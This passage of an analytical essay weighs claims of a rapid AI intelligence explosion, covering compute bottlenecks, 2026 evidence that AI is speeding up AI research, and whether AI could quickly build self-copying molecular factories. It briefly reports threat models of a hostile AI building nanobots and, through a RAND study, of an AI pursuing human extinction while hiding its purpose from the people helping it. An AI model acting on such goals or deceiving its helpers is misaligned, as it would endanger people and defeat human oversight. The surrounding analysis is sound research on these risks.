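Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Some of the measured software progress may therefore have depended on having more chips. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips eventually gains nothing from new algorithms, because they help only with training runs larger than it can carry out. More hopefully, they also suggest that researchers may have concentrated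 on methods for large runs because they expected more chips, and that a shortage would give them a reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

The basic model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli notes that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separately tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Given the value he uses for how well one task can substitute for another, AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370-fold.

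An explosion in Tadepalli's model requires both the range of tasks and the efficiency to grow fast enough, which happens in 49 percent of his simulations. However, he counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out those needed for experiments and training. The 49 percent therefore applies only if neither experiments nor training holds research back.

Davidson and Houlden's estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* are easier to compare with claim B. They give about a 60 percent chance that automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a millionfold gain is six years of progress, so their probability for something like claim B would lie between 20 and 60 percent. These estimates are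 conditional on AI first automating the research.

### Experiments that need chips

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to test it. If chips are scarce, a million researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

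Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the objection with a standard formula from economics:

Research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of thinking by people or machines, and γ is the weight given to computing power. σ measures how easily computing power and thinking can replace each other.

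Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between thinking and chips, and give the two equal weight. If thinking increases a millionfold while the number of chips stays the same, research effort rises about 250,000-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, however much thinking increases. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone could cause an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

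One study estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power can substitute for thinking, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages, it is probably a good substitute for thinking. The study put σ at 2.58, which would leave plenty of room for an intelligence explosion.

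But larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of an experiment near the size of the best model rose faster than wages.

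Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. They report that their checks gave similar results, but when they calculated computing prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the threshold.

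People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. If results from a model a thousandth the size of the largest carried over to it, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. This is a good answer to a temporary shortage, but Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

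Another reply is that a low σ does not by itself show that extra researchers would add little today. In a world with all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, someone could use a low σ to argue that billions of brilliant colleagues would barely speed up the work, and they would be plainly wrong. The maximum gain also depends on how scarce chips already are relative to thinking. In the example with σ at 0.5, changing γ from a half to a hundredth raises the maximum from twofold to a hundredfold. That could allow a large burst of progress, but not one that continues indefinitely.

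### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI was already speeding up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, sustaining the acceleration requires those 4.5 points to double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

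In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a 16-point rise since February 2025, when they assume the benefit was close to zero. That works out to a productivity gain of 9 percent per point, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though apparently strengthening. They also think the staff overestimated the benefit. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point.

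But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to check this.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The figure is not independent, because Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to make the ratings. It also measures who directs the research, and Claude could direct a quarter of it without making it any faster. OpenAI's claim that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months also measures use rather than results.

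METR tested AI agents on a narrower task, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but almost stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each further 1 percent of speed. This is consistent with AI finding the easy improvements and still needing people for the rest. But the agents' results came from a single run on one small model, so they are weak evidence about research at the largest companies.

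### The shortest possible cycle

With an r of 2, the last doubling in the illustration takes four hours. In that time the AI researchers would have to think of an improvement, test it and start using it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

Ord discusses an example by Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over speeding up computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which is unlikely to happen in practice. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects such changes to stop producing gains soon if the model itself stays the same, and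 designing a better way to train models takes months.

If no doubling could take less than a month, the total for an r of 2 would rise from 14 months to 26. The researchers could still meet the one-year deadline if each monthly cycle more than tripled efficiency. Ord expects a different curve from the one in Solomonoff's example, with growth speeding up until the cycles are as short as they can get, continuing at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then leveling off near a ceiling. Forethought roughly estimates that better software could bring 12 orders of magnitude of improvement, which would leave room for the six in claim B.

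*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a threshold much like r = 1. Burtsev multiplies how much a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity by the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment. Gains build on one another if the product exceeds the rate at which further progress gets harder. Near the limit of any one method, progress gets so hard that the acceleration ends, though a new method could start it again.

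In Burtsev's simulations, the time from AGI to superintelligence is 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose these inputs to show different kinds of behaviour, not to make forecasts. In a weaker scenario, he adds a limit on hardware. If there is eight times as much computing power as AGI needs when the software is ready, hardware causes no delay. With twice as much, superintelligence arrives later, and with only three-quarters as much, AGI does too. Burtsev assumes that hardware capacity grows by about 28 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI chip capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the delays would be much shorter if that pace continued.

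He also shows that companies can pass the threshold together even when none does alone, because each uses the others' discoveries. Measurements inside one laboratory could miss this kind of acceleration.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that nobody has given good evidence for a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence. He grants that AI may reach human level, but disputes the further claim that self-improving machines would soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

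David Chalmers had supported that claim by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability determined whether someone could design a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had assumed that machine intelligence was doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad shows that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going increased 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

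Both replies are convincing, but the 18-fold increase doesn't show that acceleration is impossible. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the result (an r of about 5), even though ideas became harder to find. This figure is only weak evidence about claim B, because it concerns chips rather than software and AI wasn't doing the research. It does show that Thorstad needs more than falling research productivity, because r already takes that into account.

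His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. A shortage of chips for experiments could limit AI research in this way, and so could any task that AI remains unable to do. Research could still become ten times faster, which is enough for claim B if the sixfold trend is right.

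Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. This doesn't count against claim B, which is only about how little computing power software can use to do the same work. It matters much more for claim C, because even a million times as many AI researchers might not include one who knows how to design a molecular factory.

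## From a design to a working machine: experiments, tools and factories

Claim C is that the AI researchers will, within months, design and build a factory that assembles products molecule by molecule and can copy itself. Engineers can calculate a good deal about whether such a factory could exist, but estimating how soon anyone could build the first one is much harder because that depends on experiments nobody has done and tools nobody has.

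### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler calls the calculating part exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. He explains it in an appendix to *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book on molecular machines. Nanotechnology Now describes it as a bridge between science and engineering. Exploratory engineers use the same highly reliable scientific theories that engineers normally use to build things, but they analyse machines that nobody yet has the tools to make.

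The analysis has to be conservative because nobody can test the result. It uses only established physics and, where possible, components that are easy to analyse, and it leaves wide safety margins. For example, if a part's strength is uncertain by a factor of two, the design should still work at half the expected strength. The computers in *Nanosystems* use sliding rods because Drexler could analyse rods more confidently than molecular electronics, although electronic computers would probably be faster.

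If every part of the design passes this analysis, it sets a lower bound on what is possible, and later engineers may do better. But the analysis can show that a machine is physically possible without showing that it is buildable, because it leaves out the sequence of tools needed to get there from present workshops. It also gives no date. *Theoretical Applied Science* argues against judging molecular manufacturing as ordinary engineering. That is fair if the question is what physics allows, but claim C has a deadline, so it must also be judged as ordinary engineering.

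Spaceflight is the best case for the method. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the motion of a rocket:

Gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass at the end)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Hydrogen burned with oxygen leaves the engine at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh 8.5 times as much at launch as when it reaches orbit. With gunpowder, at about 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is 12,000. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels would be good enough but gunpowder would not. As Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out, this was 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early when he proposed three satellites to relay signals around the world, though he pictured them as crewed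 space stations.

Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they succeeded, and that a list of all the failed attempts might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky also had an advantage that Drexler lacks, because rockets already existed in 1903 as fireworks and weapons. He was calculating how far people could improve a machine that worked.

### The proposal in *Nanosystems*

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposes mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against the exact spot where it should bond. Tiny devices would make small parts, and larger devices would join these into bigger ones. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop the idea, describes a machine that might fit on a desk. It would use electricity and a simple fuel such as propane to make products of diamondoid,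 a stiff, diamond-like form of carbon.

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the main claims of the book *Nanosystems*. Machines could position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and each device could perform more than a million operations per second. A factory could build a kilogram of product in under 10^4 seconds (less than three hours) and could double its own equipment in the same time.

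If Drexler is right, the researchers in claim C would spend nearly all their time making the first device. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation places one atom, a device places 10^10 atoms in 10^4 seconds, so building a kilogram in that time takes 5 × 10^15 devices. Starting from one device that can copy itself, 52 doublings would produce that many in about six days.

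In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and writes that its proposals do not obviously break any physical law. The book supplies far more of the structure that van Inwagen demanded than most scenarios do. But Jones adds that many vital components remain "black boxes", meaning that Drexler specifies what they do but does not fully work out how they do it. He also thinks that supporters underestimate the strong forces between surfaces at this scale and the constant jostling by heat. Rintamaki is more favourable and says the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, but his review had only reached chapter 5, and mechanosynthesis is in chapter 8.

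### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a ball-shaped carbon molecule, credited Drexler with getting him interested in nanotechnology. But he thought molecular assemblers were impossible, and in 2001 he gave two reasons in *Scientific American*. He argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of the ten or so atoms in a reaction, and that so many fingers would not fit. He also argued that an atom would stick to the finger that carried it. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about this.

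Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and don't need to be held one by one. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells, also do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley welcomed their agreement that fingers would not work, then turned to a different argument, as The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* shows.

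Smalley wrote that enzymes and ribosomes need water, so an assembler that relied on them could not make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. He added that an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factory would bring molecules together with conveyors and arms, not enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by methods such as depositing vapour on a surface. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry requires water. Smalley did overstate the need for water. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with only traces of it.

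Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He wrote that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will probably react, but usually not in the way the designer wants, because many atoms have to move along a particular path and the arm controls only a few of their movements. Drexler had said that a designer could then change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley suspected that the list of reactions that would work reliably was "very, very short".

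Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, and he did win the arguments about fingers and water. But neither man could show how many reactions were usable, since that takes experiments or very accurate simulations. Even a few reactions might be enough if they included every step needed to make one stiff material. Smalley also went too far when he treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work.

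### What laboratories have built

In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name by sliding 35 xenon atoms across a piece of nickel at four kelvin. In 2003 a Japanese group used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip, to pull single atoms out of a silicon crystal and put atoms back. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important results in the field, because the group made and broke chosen bonds by mechanical force alone. The result also shows that a tip that sticks to atoms need not rule out this kind of assembly. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was less impressed, and wrote in a comment on Jones's post that nobody had yet demonstrated a single step of the kind described in *Nanosystems*, which mostly concerns carbon.

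Rintamaki lists five milestones on the route: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object of everyday size. He says researchers had reached only the first by 2024. The assembler arm in *Nanosystems* has four million atoms. A microscope that placed one atom per second without error would take 46 days to build it, or almost eight years at one atom per minute. Even repeating the Japanese experiment is hard. Rintamaki hoped to do it in three months and called the schedule "very, very, very, very ambitious".

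Chemists have done better with softer machines that work in liquid. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the inventors of molecular lifts, muscles and axles. Other groups fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and a British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and sets it down elsewhere when someone changes the acidity. Drexler favours starting with machines like these and using them to build stiffer ones, but Jones notes that nobody has explained how to do this.

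### titotal's review and the replies

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, takes its title from Yudkowsky's name for the tiny machines he thinks a hostile AI might build. It mainly describes the Nanofactory Collaboration's attempt to put Drexler's ideas into practice. The collaboration began in the early 2000s under Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. They planned to be making complex structures with many tools in parallel by 2023 and to be selling nanofactories by 2030.

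Almost all of the collaboration's published work was theoretical. In one paper they simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. If two of the tools met, they would fuse and become useless. The tool was supposed to leave the carbon pair behind when it pulled away from the surface, but taking the pair back required less energy than leaving it. A version with germanium at the tip succeeded in only one simulation out of five, and a version with silicon never did. The collaboration later reported that a better simulation of the germanium tool worked every time. titotal finds this hard to believe, though a commenter suggests that the earlier calculation neglected the energy of the atoms' vibrations.

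The collaboration's only experimental team, led by Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is so hard to image that they could not have told whether an atom was in the right place. They switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. titotal concludes that, at the current rate of research, molecular manufacturing is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. titotal acknowledges that this estimate is a guess, but the team's experience with diamond is evidence that a practical obstacle can defeat a design that looks sound on paper.

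Several readers replied that the review was about human researchers and said little about a superintelligence, which might overcome these obstacles. titotal answered that pointing out physical difficulties is the only possible evidence against such a claim. Both sides have a point. The collaboration had little money and few people, so its slow progress doesn't show how fast a million researchers would work. But a million researchers would still have to check whether they had placed an atom correctly, and anyone who expects them to manage it in months should be able to suggest how.

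Other readers said that an AI could use engineered biology instead of diamondoid, so it hardly matters if one route fails. This led to an argument over an analogy in which Alice warns ten times that a ship's boilers will explode and sink it. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. One commenter thought that her listeners should now trust the prediction somewhat less. Another replied that the original worry was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an example. If an example turns out to be wrong, the prediction should still seem a little less likely, particularly if the people making it had picked that example as their clearest one.

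### What biology shows and what it doesn't

The living cell is an existence proof for some parts of claim C but not for others.

| Part of claim C | Working example | What nobody has shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly molecule by molecule | Ribosomes join amino acids into proteins | The same precision with stiff materials |
| Self-copying | Bacteria, some in under an hour | A self-copying machine that needs no living cell |
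| Products of metal, silicon or diamond | Furnaces and chip factories make them in bulk | A machine that builds them atom by atom |
| Stiff machinery that works without water | Single steps under a microscope | A three-dimensional structure, a motor or an assembler |
| Design and construction within months | None | Any route that short |

Cells also show how far engineers are from designing a self-copying machine from scratch. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes by cutting down an existing genome. Their first designs, based on what was known about each gene, did not produce living cells. They then found by trial and error which genes the cell needed, but they did not know what 149 of the 473 did.

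### Why more thinking may not shorten the route

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects powerful AI to speed up science enormously, but not without limit. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) compares such an AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre and discusses what would hold it back. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator that illustrates his argument, lists five limiting factors.

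- Experiments take real time. To a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a two-week wait for a part feels like almost two years.
- Some problems need new data. Nobody has tables of which molecules react reliably when a machine presses them together.
- Some systems are too complex to predict, however clever the researcher is.
- People may refuse permission, or the work may depend on them. For claim C, that could mean a supplier who won't sell a microscope.
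- Physical laws set limits that no amount of thinking can change.

Amodei believes that intelligence will get around some of these factors over time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones in a dish. He predicts that biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. If the same tenfold speed-up applied to molecular manufacturing, titotal's 60 years would shrink to six. This estimate combines two guesses about different fields, but it suggests that someone can be very optimistic about AI and still not expect claim C within months.

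In a footnote, Amodei says that the effect of smarter AI "will eventually be limited by non-intelligence factors". A critic in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* saw no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans. Another commenter there argued that AI would reach nanotechnology fairly quickly if physics allows it, and that nanotechnology would then remove the limit on experiments. Nanotechnology can't help with claim C, because the researchers don't have it until they have built the first factory. More usefully, the same commenter suggested that humanlike robots might run experiments at least ten times as fast as an AI that has to work through people.

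*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on how people become experts and finds that practice improves their skill only if they get good feedback. Weather forecasters become skilled because they soon learn whether they were right, while many intelligence analysts gain little from experience because they often never find out. Moriarty's team had the same problem as the analysts when working with diamond, since they couldn't see what they had done. The review still concludes that AI could become a major power within days or weeks, but only in the sense that nobody has shown that it must take longer.

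Missing data may delay progress rather than stop it permanently. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reaches that conclusion about the data needed to train AI for ordinary jobs. Companies could collect much of that data from people who already do those jobs. But nobody works in a nanofactory, so the researchers in claim C would have to produce their data by experiment.

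### Factories that build factories

Forethought also makes the best-developed case that the physical world could change quickly, through a three-stage process it calls an industrial explosion. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then take over the work, including building more robots. In the last stage, very small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

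To estimate how fast robots could multiply, Forethought compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half of their physical capital, so if they made only factories and machines, they could double their stock in about two years. Better direction by AI might shorten this to one year. People also learn to make things more cheaply as production grows, and Forethought guesses that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, which suggests how fast robots might eventually multiply.

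Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. After about six years, each doubling would take only a few days. Reaching that point would take about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and about ten if it doubled after every five. Forethought acknowledges that one machine that is hard to copy could slow this growth.

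Even the shortest of these times is longer than claim C allows. But to build one molecular factory, the researchers need a few thousand good microscopes, vacuum chambers and robot arms, not a transformed economy. Present industry might supply this equipment in a year or two if someone paid for it. Forethought acknowledges that AI might develop nanotechnology before an industrial explosion. The industrial explosion matters more for what happens after the first factory works.

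### Working backwards from the requirements

Epoch AI says people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI proposes testing such claims by defining the technology precisely, stating what the AI can do, and estimating the time or resources it would need. It knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double within weeks.

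Epoch AI suggests that analysts can assume a billion AIs at the level of top human experts, in answer to the common objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If those AIs could build a technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If not, the analysis at least shows what extra ability a superintelligence would need.

A team at RAND, an American research organisation, applied similar discipline to the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They compared the physical effects of nuclear war, disease and climate change with what it would take to kill every human.

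The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate changes to the climate, although either would be immensely difficult to cause. In every case, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team found overall that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself.

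To try to refute its own sceptical hypothesis, the team had to replace a vague fear with quantities and requirements that others can check. The study is less informative about threats it didn't examine, including molecular manufacturing, and it didn't estimate how likely an AI is to acquire the four abilities.

### How long would claim C take?

We can apply Epoch AI's three steps to claim C with invented but explicit numbers. The technology is a single device that makes stiff structures atom by atom and can copy itself. The AI is the population in claim A, which would do 25 million years of thinking in six months. Thinking time is therefore plentiful, and the delay comes from experiments that must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result.

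Suppose that 200 such rounds separate present laboratories from the first device. If each round takes a week, the work takes nearly four years. At a day per round it takes between six and seven months, and at an hour per round, about eight days. Extra microscopes let researchers test more ideas in each round but don't shorten it. A laboratory that opens a vacuum chamber to fit a new part often has to bake the chamber for a day or more before using it again, so even an average of one day per round would require very good automation. A shortage of chips would limit the simulations that might make some rounds unnecessary.

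The main weakness of the estimate is that nobody knows whether the work would take 20 rounds or 20,000. Anyone who thinks it would take months has to argue either that simulation could remove most of the rounds or that robots could make them very short. The Nanofactory Collaboration's experience counts against the first argument, because its simulations did not show that the diamond surface would be too hard to image.

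Claim C is conceivable, and no known law of physics rules out the factory. But nobody can build it yet, because nobody can name the steps from a microscope that moves single atoms to a machine that copies itself. The deadline has even less support. A more modest version, in which AI researchers redesign living cells to make new materials, could arrive much sooner, because cells already copy themselves and biologists already know how to alter them. The cells would still be limited to products they can make in water.

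## How far to trust a claim that something cannot be done

Richard Smalley already had a Nobel Prize in chemistry when he wrote that molecular assemblers were impossible. His eminence should make us doubt him if we follow the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's First Law, that a distinguished older scientist is almost certainly right about what is possible and very probably wrong about what is impossible. Clarke was half joking, since he added that physicists count as elderly from the age of thirty. But he drew the law from real cases, which he sorted into two kinds of error in *Profiles of the Future* (1962).

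In a failure of nerve, someone has all the relevant facts and refuses to accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, someone reasons correctly from the known facts but makes no allowance for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example of the second error is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Astronomers later learned this by using the spectroscope, which separates starlight into its colours.

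### Newcomb and the flying machine

The eminent American astronomer Simon Newcomb published "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. According to a newspaper summary, *The Prospect for Flying*, his main objection came from a law of nature. If an inventor enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long weighs eight times as much and has four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight. Newcomb accepted that a tiny machine might fly but thought one large enough to be useful would be too heavy.

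His geometry was right, but he wrongly assumed that wing area alone determines how much a machine can lift. Lift also grows with the square of speed, so the machine that is twice as long can stay up by flying 41 percent faster. A Boeing 747 carries about 100 times as much weight per square metre of wing as the Wrights' first aeroplane did, and it flies nearly 20 times as fast. Higher speed takes more power per kilogram, so flight depended on an engine that could deliver enough power for its weight, which petrol engines could just do by 1903.

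Newcomb claimed only that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could produce a practical flying machine. In the same article, quoted by Today in Science History, he thought the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. Clarke calls Newcomb's claim about flying machines a failure of nerve because the means of flight already existed. But Clarke also says that Newcomb didn't understand aerodynamics, which sounds more like ignorance than timidity.

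### Rutherford and the atom

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, doubted for years that anyone could put its energy to use. A 1923 newspaper report, *The Power of the Atom*, described him as doubtful, and in 1933 *Nature* reported his warning that hopes of getting power from atomic transmutations were "the merest moonshine".

Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, points out that Rutherford was discussing a particular method, in which a machine fires protons at atoms. A proton that struck a lithium nucleus released far more energy than it carried. But only about one proton in a hundred million struck a nucleus, so the beam used millions of times more energy than the reactions gave back. Rutherford was right about this method, which still isn't a source of power.

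The false premise was that every reaction needs its own particle from outside. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. The split releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei, so the reaction can sustain itself. A team in Chicago built the first reactor to do this in 1942, five years after Rutherford's death.

Clarke treats Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as a failure of imagination, since nobody knew about fission then. But the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and, by his own account, thought of a chain reaction within weeks. He had noticed which of Rutherford's premises might be false, though he didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Someone judging an impossibility claim today can also look for premises that might be false, without having to guess the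 discovery itself.

### The many ends of Moore's law

In 1999 Intel engineer Paul Packan warned in *Science* that chipmakers knew of no solution to several problems with smaller transistors. One was that the insulating layer inside each transistor was becoming so thin that current would leak through it. In 2007 Intel began using a hafnium-based insulator instead, and transistors continued to shrink. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Moore's law was dead, and within days Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said it was alive. Huang was talking about the price of chips and Gelsinger about the number of transistors, so both could have been right.

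Some pessimists were right about part of the trend. Processor clock speeds, for example, have risen little since the mid-2000s. The premature forecasts don't refute later ones, such as Dettmers's about GPUs, because exponential growth has to end at some point. But they are a reason to ask which quantity is supposed to stop growing, and which material or design the forecaster assumes engineers will keep.

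### Possible things that did not arrive

Enthusiasts have made errors too. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon had helped write programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles by searching through possible steps, and he expected the approach to extend to harder work. But the number of possible steps exploded as problems grew, and nobody knew how to give a program ordinary knowledge of the world. Simon wrongly assumed that a small success could be scaled up, which was the opposite of Newcomb's mistake.

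By Clarke's First Law, Simon was almost certainly right, because he was a distinguished scientist who said that something was possible. He may yet be right about that, but the law doesn't cover timing, so a prediction can satisfy it and still be decades early.

Outside AI, the fast-breeder reactor is a good example. It turns the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly waste, into plutonium, and can produce more fuel than it uses. American engineers showed in the 1950s that this works. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener suspected in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* that construction of such reactors would begin in the mid-1970s, with many built in the 1980s and 1990s. France opened a full-size one in 1986 and closed it about a decade later. Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium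 fire in 1995 and hardly ran again. Only a handful of fast-breeder reactors operate today.

Breeder reactors broke no law of physics, and engineers knew how to build them. Their supporters had expected uranium to become scarce, but it stayed cheap, so power companies had little reason to pay for a more expensive and troublesome reactor. Clarke claimed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it badly enough. The last condition makes his claim almost impossible to test, because he could always say that nobody wanted breeder reactors badly enough.

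The economist John Kay thinks such disappointments were common. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he argues that someone who had extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred. The forecast would have been too low only in electronics.

### Counting hits and misses

Stories like these can't show how often experts are wrong. People remember Newcomb because aeroplanes are everywhere, but few remember the scientists who correctly dismissed ideas that never worked. For example, in 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual-motion machines and methods for squaring the circle with ruler and compass. It was right about both, though mathematicians didn't prove the second impossible until 1882.

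A fair test needs forecasts that nobody picked for being right or wrong. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45 percent were judged correct. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 percent to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident, though he admits the wording is ambiguous.

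Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned another test from the firm Arb Research. Arb searched for predictions in about a third of the nonfiction by three science-fiction writers, who are famous for their stories rather than for their accuracy. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

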